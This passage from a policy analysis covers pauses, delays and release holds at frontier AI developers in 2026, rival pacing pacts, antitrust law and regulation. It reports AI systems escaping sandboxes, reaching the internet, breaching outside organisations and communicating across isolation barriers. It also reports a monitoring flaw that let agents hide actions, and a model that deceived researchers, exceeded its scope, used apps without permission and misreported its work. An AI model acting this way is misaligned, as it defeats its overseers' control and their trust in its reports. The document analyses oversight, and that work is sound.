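| Anthropic, releases | General release of some new frontier models | Updates to existing model lines | Misuse safeguards below a new, higher standard | Open-ended | Better systems for detecting and preventing misuse |
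| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Safety and security research | The end of the model's training | 14 days for each model | The passing of time |

### Stops that followed an incident

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that by 7 August OpenAI had paused any internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

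Anthropic cut back some of its testing and training in the same summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting where a model practises, so the pause removed only some exercises from training.

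Two leading developers had therefore each slowed part of their work in the same summer. This slightly resembles the FDA's hold on all three painkiller programmes, but each company was dealing with its own incident, and neither had authority over a third developer. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4.6 model on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the model and paused training of its most capable systems. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

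OpenAI spent the 11 days on repairs. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The Tribune reported that some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

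Some of the benefit went to other companies. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software, that would let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. This made companies that had not paused, including any rivals that use Brotli, a little safer, while OpenAI bore the delay.

A developer can justify pausing to fix a known fault more easily than pausing as a precaution. Engineers know what they have to repair, so the first days of the pause reduce the danger considerably, while another week after the repair reduces it much less. In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts a delay only if it greatly reduces the hazard, and repairing a known fault is one of the few things that could do that quickly. The developer also loses little ground. At the rate Epoch AI measured, 11 days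 of progress amount to less than half a point on its capabilities index.

Outside checks on the repairs were limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, described flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. At Vermont Yankee, by contrast, the regulator's staff read the data and the new calculation before the reactor's power rose again.

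OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A competitor that had decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

### A cancelled model and two late ones

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during its September pause, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

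OpenAI described the fault more mildly. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so its customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on which day in October it had intended to release the earlier model.

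OpenAI seems to have stayed near the front despite that wait. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also kept selling during the hold. Gangwar noted that it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation became public, within days of the start of the training pause.

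GPT-6.1 Astra used applications without permission and misreported its work. Its business customers would have been the first to suffer from these faults, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will hold back a model that would harm its own customers. A developer would find it harder to hold back a model that customers love but that could help a stranger build a weapon, or that speeds up research faster than anyone can supervise it.

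According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic delayed Mythos by four months. He cited the delay, along with Anthropic's refusal to do business with firms under Chinese government control, as evidence that the company accepts losses to keep to its principles. Four months is longer than most leads over American rivals, so if Anthropic was ahead when the delay began, a competitor could have caught up before it ended.

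Less is known about Meta's delay. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had put off a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, the argument being that it is enough for each company to hold back its own dangerous models. That works only if every developer judges its own models strictly, even when a rival is about to overtake it.

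### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, as Amodei announced in the second part of his essay on pacing. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The Associated Press quoted his reason as wanting to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". He said he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him.

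However, the circumstances were unusual. Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and eleven days earlier it had raised $81 billion by listing its shares. It could afford to wait with that much new money, but it also had new shareholders who expected growth, so it is hard to infer a motive from the timing.

Smaller internal projects continued during the delay, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards over the preceding months, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Mathur reported that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Those teams build the next model and make it usable, so moving their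 members probably slows capability work by more than the six-week delay, and for longer, because a team can't get its members back the moment a training run begins.

Much of the work was meant to prevent theft. Anthropic set up computing clusters with tightly restricted access and began to require their use for training and running its most sensitive models. It planned to move more research into similar clusters to protect its methods from theft too. It was also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. By then it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI-driven searches were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. If so, a rival that has not searched probably has thousands of undiscovered flaws.

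The rest of the work was on alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic was revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Before adding significant new algorithms to training, it was also checking whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor a model that used them. A new model benefits from this work only if the developer does it before pretraining, which is a good reason to put a gate there as well as before release.

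Accounts of the second measure, the hold on releases, differ. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that it had delayed only some of them, until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Business Today's account fits the other evidence better, since Scripps News also noted that Anthropic had kept updating its top Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Claude Mythos 5.2 was already out by 9 November. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches, but customers could still buy new Anthropic models that month.

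The third measure was the experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier-advancing model for capability research. Safety and security researchers may use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. The wait gives people some time to study a new model's properties before researchers use it to help develop the next one.

A safety gate with a fixed end date works only if someone can extend it. The FDA has 30 days to review an application to begin human trials, and it can order a hold before they end. Only Anthropic can order a hold during its own 14-day period. The exemption for safety work may also be hard to police, because some of that work makes models more capable. For example, an agent that learns to find software flaws for the security team also gets better at reading code, which is a large part of AI research.

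### What rivals did in the same weeks

Competitors released models during these holds. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. Google was about to introduce Gemini 4 Argon at the time. By the time Anthropic announced its own delay, Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the last of these on 18 November and described it as offering frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (The Free Press Journal), Neon replaced Argon, which had launched on 1 October. Argon had lasted 48 days, six days longer than the minimum length of Anthropic's delay.

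Frequent releases do not necessarily mean rapid progress, though. Google designed Carbon for its hardest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday tasks, and Neon for work in between. It claimed that Neon at its default setting cost 32 per cent less per task than Carbon. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, put the saving at about 17 per cent and described the gain as small. Neon still ranked third on the company's general intelligence index and first on its index of coding agents.

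Google's Neon was on sale 12 days before Amodei published his essay, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out a day before Neon. Unless word of the delay had leaked, neither company could have been taking advantage of it or ignoring an invitation to join it. A fair test of how they respond would have to examine decisions they made after 30 November, and a decision to train a large model usually becomes public long after it is made.

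Market share would not reveal the effect of the delay any sooner. Models reach customers months after pretraining begins, so any sales that Anthropic loses by starting in January instead of November should show up in 2027. Its sales in late 2026 depend on models it had already trained and on the releases it held back, and rivals were cutting prices and improving their products at the same time.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the day of the announcement, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz, who covered both essays, reported no matching delay or waiting period at OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind does best to race until it catches up, so the model would not predict a delay from such a company yet.

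### Holds that nobody hears about

The number of these cases doesn't show that developers usually stop when safety requires it. If a company considers ten holds in a year, rejects seven and announces three, the public learns only about the three. A regulator has a file on every application, including those it readily approved, but a developer with a unilateral gate has no duty to record the times it saw a warning sign and went ahead.

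A developer can call a hold only over a problem it knows about, which favours developers that look less hard. Until METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's systems, nobody had found a weakness that could have let agents there conceal actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI lost 11 days in September partly because it noticed that a model had reached the internet. A competitor with poorer monitoring might have had the same incident and lost no time.

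Companies also have reasons to advertise restraint. When Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, the American midterm elections were less than two months away and members of Congress were asking for action on AI. Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, Altman by early afternoon and Demis Hassabis that evening. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

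David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid to capture regulators or an election trick. OpenAI paused eight days later, but it did so because a model had escaped, so the pause hardly counts as a response to Sacks. Anthropic postponed its model after 11 weeks, when the election was over. The timing makes a simple electoral motive less likely, but Anthropic may still have had political reasons, since a new Congress was about to arrive and calls for restrictions were growing.

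### Which practices spread

The holds are also relevant to Amodei's "race to the top", the claim that one company's good practice pushes others to adopt it. He counts on the competition for staff and customers, on rivals adopting safety techniques that a company has published, and on detailed risk reports that help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works through many separate choices and people tend to underestimate it.

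Some practices did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. thezvi, a frequent critic of the strategy, values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google now publish, because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. A White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

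thezvi found that neither company gave its embedded evaluators the full employee-like access it had announced. He attributed this to the cost and nuisance of protecting trade secrets, not to bad faith. The shortfall is a problem for the race to the top because job candidates can easily see that a company has embedded evaluators, but not how many of its systems those evaluators may open. A rival can therefore embed evaluators too and give them less access.

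Customers seem to reward the kinds of safety they would notice if missing. Google advertised that Neon passed 99.2 per cent of an internal honesty test and kept Carbon's protections against severe misuse. It also planned to limit a version for cyber work to trusted defenders. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over conduct that would have annoyed or harmed paying customers. Neither company had to imitate Anthropic to do this, because business customers already want an agent that is honest and stays within its instructions, but they have much less reason to care whether their supplier waited two weeks before using a model in research.

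The practices that clearly spread took some staff time, caused some embarrassment and required developers to give up a little secrecy. So far, no practice setting back a developer's progress by weeks has spread in a way that can be traced to Anthropic's example. OpenAI's two longest stops followed its own incidents, and both came before Anthropic delayed its next model. Other developers may still copy the delay and the waiting period, since they could hardly have reorganised their research within days of the essay. But Amodei's account of recruitment gives little reason to expect this. A company that loses a few candidates to Anthropic can win them back by publishing a risk report, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of a two-month lead.

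Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it would accept if its rivals were bound too. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, with a regulator able to extend it. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. The two rules cover slightly different models, because the legal wait would apply only after a large jump in capability, while the voluntary one applies to any model that advances the frontier. Anthropic also calls its version an experiment and hopes to formalise such steps over time. Even so, the difference is in the direction predicted by Gan's model, in which a developer accepts much more delay when its rivals have to wait too.

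## Agreements between rival developers and antitrust law

Developers willing to wait longer if their rivals also had to wait could make a conditional agreement among themselves. Each would promise to stop at a set point if named rivals also stopped. The promise would take effect only once enough of them had joined, and outsiders would check compliance.

The heads of the largest companies first supported the idea on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seeking deals with authoritarian governments. Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) agreed with him, according to Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin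 thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied without endorsing the call. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their own models because customers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

Endorsing an essay is much less of a commitment than signing an agreement, which would have to specify its members, the point at which they stop and the evidence that lets them continue.

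### A pact among three developers

Suppose that three equally advanced developers compete for a market worth $300 billion to the company that comes out ahead and nothing to the other two. A catastrophe would destroy the market. The chance of one is 5 per cent if all three pause, and each developer that races adds 15 points. Developers that make the same choice have the same chance of winning. If one pauses, it wins 10 per cent of the time and the two racers 45 per cent each. If two pause, they win 10 per cent of the time each and the racer 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they give the following expected values:

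| Who pauses | Chance of catastrophe | Value to each developer that pauses | Value to each developer that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | – | $50 billion |
| One developer | 35% | $19.5 billion | $87.8 billion |
| Two developers | 20% | $24 billion | $192 billion |
| All three | 5% | $95 billion | – |

A developer that pauses alone makes everyone safer but loses more than half of its expected value. If all three developers pause, each nearly doubles its expected value. If only two agree to pause, they get $24 billion each, less than half of what they would get if all three raced, so they would do better to abandon the pact. The third developer gets $192 billion, twice what it would get by joining, so it has no reason to sign.

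The pact can solve this by taking effect only once all three developers have signed. A developer then risks nothing by signing first, because it keeps racing until the others sign. The last to decide can no longer benefit from the others' restraint without signing. It gets $95 billion if it signs and $50 billion if it doesn't. A pact that takes effect with two members collapses, though it looks easier to set up.

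A pact can have enough members without including every AI company. Suppose a third developer is far behind, and wins 4 per cent of the time when everyone races and 10 per cent when the two leaders pause. Each leader's value then rises from $72 billion to $108 billion if both pause, even though the third never joins. So the pact has to cover the developers that could overtake its members during the pause, and a longer pause needs more members.

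Signing also gives members an incentive to cheat. A member that secretly races while the other two pause expects $192 billion. If outsiders catch it immediately and the pact collapses, it gets $50 billion, as in the original race. In this example, cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is at least 68 per cent. Gan similarly argues that, under any common pace, a developer improves its odds by secretly advancing while everyone else complies.

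*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a pact of this kind among the ways developers could work together. Members would agree to pause development if a model breached certain safety thresholds, an idea Felstead takes from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. There is also a small precedent for allowing one outsider to examine several rivals. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

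### Why a court might call it a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It leaves each company free to slow down on its own, so Anthropic's delay in November carried much less legal risk than a joint delay would have. A conditional agreement relies on the promise "we stop if you stop," which also brings it under section 1.

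Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies reached an illegal deal largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules. Without a signed pact, they will find it difficult to show that four executives who praised the same proposal in public had actually agreed to do something.

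Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court does not consider their effects or the companies' reasons for making them. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, puts price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as restricting output, and the firm doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output.

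Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing benefits against harms. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Courts are more likely to apply this rule to a restraint that is ancillary, meaning that a legitimate joint project needs it to work.

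Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse and more dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The usual argument for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument, since it starts from the claim that competition makes developers go too fast.

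Clubic reported that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and favour competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. He has a point about total output over time, because a catastrophe would destroy the market. But a court would have to accept a forecast of a disaster that has not happened and weigh it against a slowdown that customers would notice within months.

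The wording of the pact matters too. Holland & Knight contrasts companies that agree to slow development together with those that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by speaking of a slowdown, when they could have talked about designing safety protocols together and treated any delay as a consequence. But better wording would not help much if the members' emails showed that the delay was the purpose.

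### Sharing safety work without agreeing on speed

The legal risk is lowest when developers share technical facts. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging properly designed reports of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this policy a useful template for reports of incidents, model vulnerabilities and malicious uses. If OpenAI finds a way for agents to hide their actions from a monitor, it can warn Google without discussing when either company will release its next model.

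Shared safety standards are a little riskier. Rivals may agree on how to test a model and on a minimum that everyone should meet, but they risk breaking antitrust law if the minimum becomes a maximum. Clubic cites European carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars. A safety standard therefore needs to leave every developer free to exceed it.

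Agreements on release dates, training budgets or the pace of research are at the other end of the range. Amodei's second step extends to agreements of this kind. According to Holland & Knight, it could limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei's plan could also take the form of capability checkpoints. A model that could break into software at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer went further. Because each developer would stop only when its own model reached the checkpoint, as in a drug trial, this resembles a product standard more than a quota. It is uncertain how a court would treat it, however, and a checkpoint that no developer could pass for two years would look a lot like a quota.

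### What legal protection is available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for competitors that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Three developers that built a shared test for AI sabotage could use the Act.

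An agreement on development speed probably could not qualify as a joint venture under the Act. The Act's definition excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, and a limit on each developer's own training runs is such a restriction. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as partial, and a venture that qualifies can still lose an antitrust case under the rule of reason.

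Developers could also describe their planned agreement in detail to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which would say whether the department currently intended to challenge it. The head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, invited frontier developers to bring him their concerns and promised to meet them. A favourable letter would greatly reduce the risk of a government lawsuit, and a judge in a private case might find it persuasive. But Mondaq notes that such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, so subscribers like the four plaintiffs could still sue.

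The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One submission to the agencies recommended a safe harbour for research collaborations, with a threshold of 25 per cent of the market. A safe harbour limited to small market shares would be of little use to a pacing pact, which works only if it includes nearly every leading developer.

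A statutory exemption would give the firmest protection, since Congress can shield an agreement from private lawsuits as well as from the agencies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. He is right about evaluators and incident reports, which are already legal. An exemption matters mainly for agreed limits on speed, which the three-developer pact needs.

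### Who would check

Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators to make any promise about pacing verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

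Evaluators might also ease the antitrust problem. If rivals checked each other, they would learn one another's training plans, which is the kind of exchange that worries enforcers. An evaluator could instead see everything and tell the other members only whether a developer had complied.

By late November, the two companies had made these arrangements:

| Evaluator and host | Scale | Subject | What the evaluator may publish |
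|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | A broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Its own assessments, without prior approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports |
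| METR at OpenAI | One assessment agreed, a second under discussion | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not announced in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Selected findings, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

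The summer pilot came before the pledges and had the tightest rules. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and that their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the public summary. The evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own.

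METR has much better terms at Anthropic than other evaluators do. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have had access since October to roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and that METR can tell the public whether it thinks they are justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that conducts narrow biosafety reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

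Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, had been more questionable. The consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which agreed to pay it for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

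OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the agreements gives an evaluator the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further.

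For a pacing pact, the subjects in the table matter more than the number of badges. To catch a member that is secretly racing, an evaluator has to know when large training runs start, how much computing power goes to capability research, and which unreleased models the researchers are using. METR's team at Anthropic could probably learn much of this. OpenAI's four projects would not require the company to reveal a new training run outside their scope. The companies are also reluctant because they fear that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, and having one organisation check every member of a pact would make that fear worse.

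### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits:

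- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into technical systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and oversees repairs.

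The companies will also meet to set safety standards and best practices. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until then, the accord is voluntary and includes no penalties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

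The accord has several features of a conditional agreement, such as named members and outside checks. But a company's duties do not depend on what the others do, and no audit finding obliges anyone to pause. Gan notes that the companies do not have to publish the audits, so a rival could not use them to decide whether to slow down. Because the accord does not cover development speed, its signatories are further from violating section 1, although regular meetings between competitors may still raise antitrust concerns.

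Gan used his model of three racing developers to estimate how much such an accord could achieve. He supposed that audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But the developers also raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because the extra safety work made speed less dangerous. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 46 per cent, so the faster race cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

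The estimate may make the accord look more effective than it would be in one respect. The model devotes 25 per cent of computing power to safety and 75 per cent to research, which leaves none for customers, and it does not count their payments. A real company would not give up all its sales, so it might resist such a large safety share, though it would also have less room to speed up. Gan did not model what auditors might find. An audit that uncovered a flaw like the one in OpenAI's monitoring could lower the danger without any change in the safety budget.

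### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

Antitrust officials distrust an exemption partly because the companies asking for it already lead the market. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already allows legitimate safety work.

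The worry that safety agreements could restrict competition is reasonable. aicentral points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may clear it. Audits and secure computing clusters take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Gan's results also give the critics some support. All three developers in his model are far better off under a common rule, counting only their own profits, and antitrust law exists to stop companies from profiting by agreeing to compete less.

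A pause, however, is a poor way to keep newcomers out. While the leaders wait, everyone behind them gets closer, and in the three-developer example the company outside the pact gains the most. The standards are more likely than the pause to keep newcomers out. Members could reduce that risk by applying the gate only at a dangerous level of capability, letting any developer join on the same terms, and leaving the tests to a body that none of them controls. They could also let the agreement expire unless an agency renewed it.

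Kanter's argument works for faults that customers notice, but it is less convincing when everyone shares the danger and only one company bears the cost of waiting. Congress could exempt a pact against such dangers from antitrust law, but the exemption would not require anyone to sign, and the developer that expects to gain $192 billion by staying out could still refuse.

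## What a law binding every domestic developer would need

A developer can refuse to join a pact, but it could not opt out of a law that set the same gate for every frontier developer in the country. To work, the law would have to cover the company that gains most by staying out, the regulator would have to know when that company had reached the gate, and breaking the rule would have to cost more than it earned. No American or European law met all three conditions by December 2026.

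### The parts of an enforceable gate

The law first has to define the developers it covers. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the version one chamber had passed, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

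The law also needs a trigger that works the same way for everyone. Regulators can count computing operations fairly easily, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. Amodei prefers checkpoints based on capability and thinks developers could get around limits on computing power more easily, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* A law could use both measures by requiring a test for any model above a computing threshold and using the result to determine whether its developer must stop. The regulator, or a laboratory it licenses, would have to run the same test on every model, because if developers tested their own, the least thorough one would be the last to have to stop.

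Developers should have to report before they start a large training run, before internal deployment and before release. An early report gives the regulator time to prepare. The regulator also needs inspectors who can read logs, question staff and check how much computing power a run is using, because otherwise it knows only what the developer chooses to report. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work if they answered to the regulator.

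The regulator must be able to order a hold if the evidence is poor, and it needs a deadline for deciding. The law must also say what happens if the regulator misses that deadline. If work may continue by default, as under the FDA's 30-day review, an overworked regulator lets models through without reviewing the evidence. Requiring developers to wait would instead let a backlog stop their work without anyone having decided on a pause. A law could allow one extension, after which the regulator would have to publish its reasons for a hold or let the developer continue.

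A developer also needs somewhere to appeal a hold. The hold should stay in force during the appeal, or any company with good lawyers could keep training until the case ended. But when leads last two months, a court that takes a year to correct a mistake acts too late to help, so the law would have to set a deadline of a few weeks for the appeal as well.

### What the existing laws can stop

None of the five laws below expressly lets a regulator stop a training run, and only the European one lets a regulator block a release.

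| Law | Developers it covers | Duties before release | Strongest power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models used more than 10^25 operations, and others the European Commission designates | Notice that a model will pass the threshold | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California SB 53 | Those above 10^26 operations, with most duties on large developers | Safety framework and reports on internal risks | None beyond disclosure and fines |
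| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | None beyond disclosure and fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | As in California, plus a company filing and, from 2028, annual audits | None beyond disclosure and fines |
| California SB 813 | None | None | None |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission can evaluate the model itself (Article 92) and can require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). But these powers depend on the European market. The Act largely leaves out research and development before a model goes on sale, so a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house for a year and use it to build successors, and the Commission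 would have no European launch to block.

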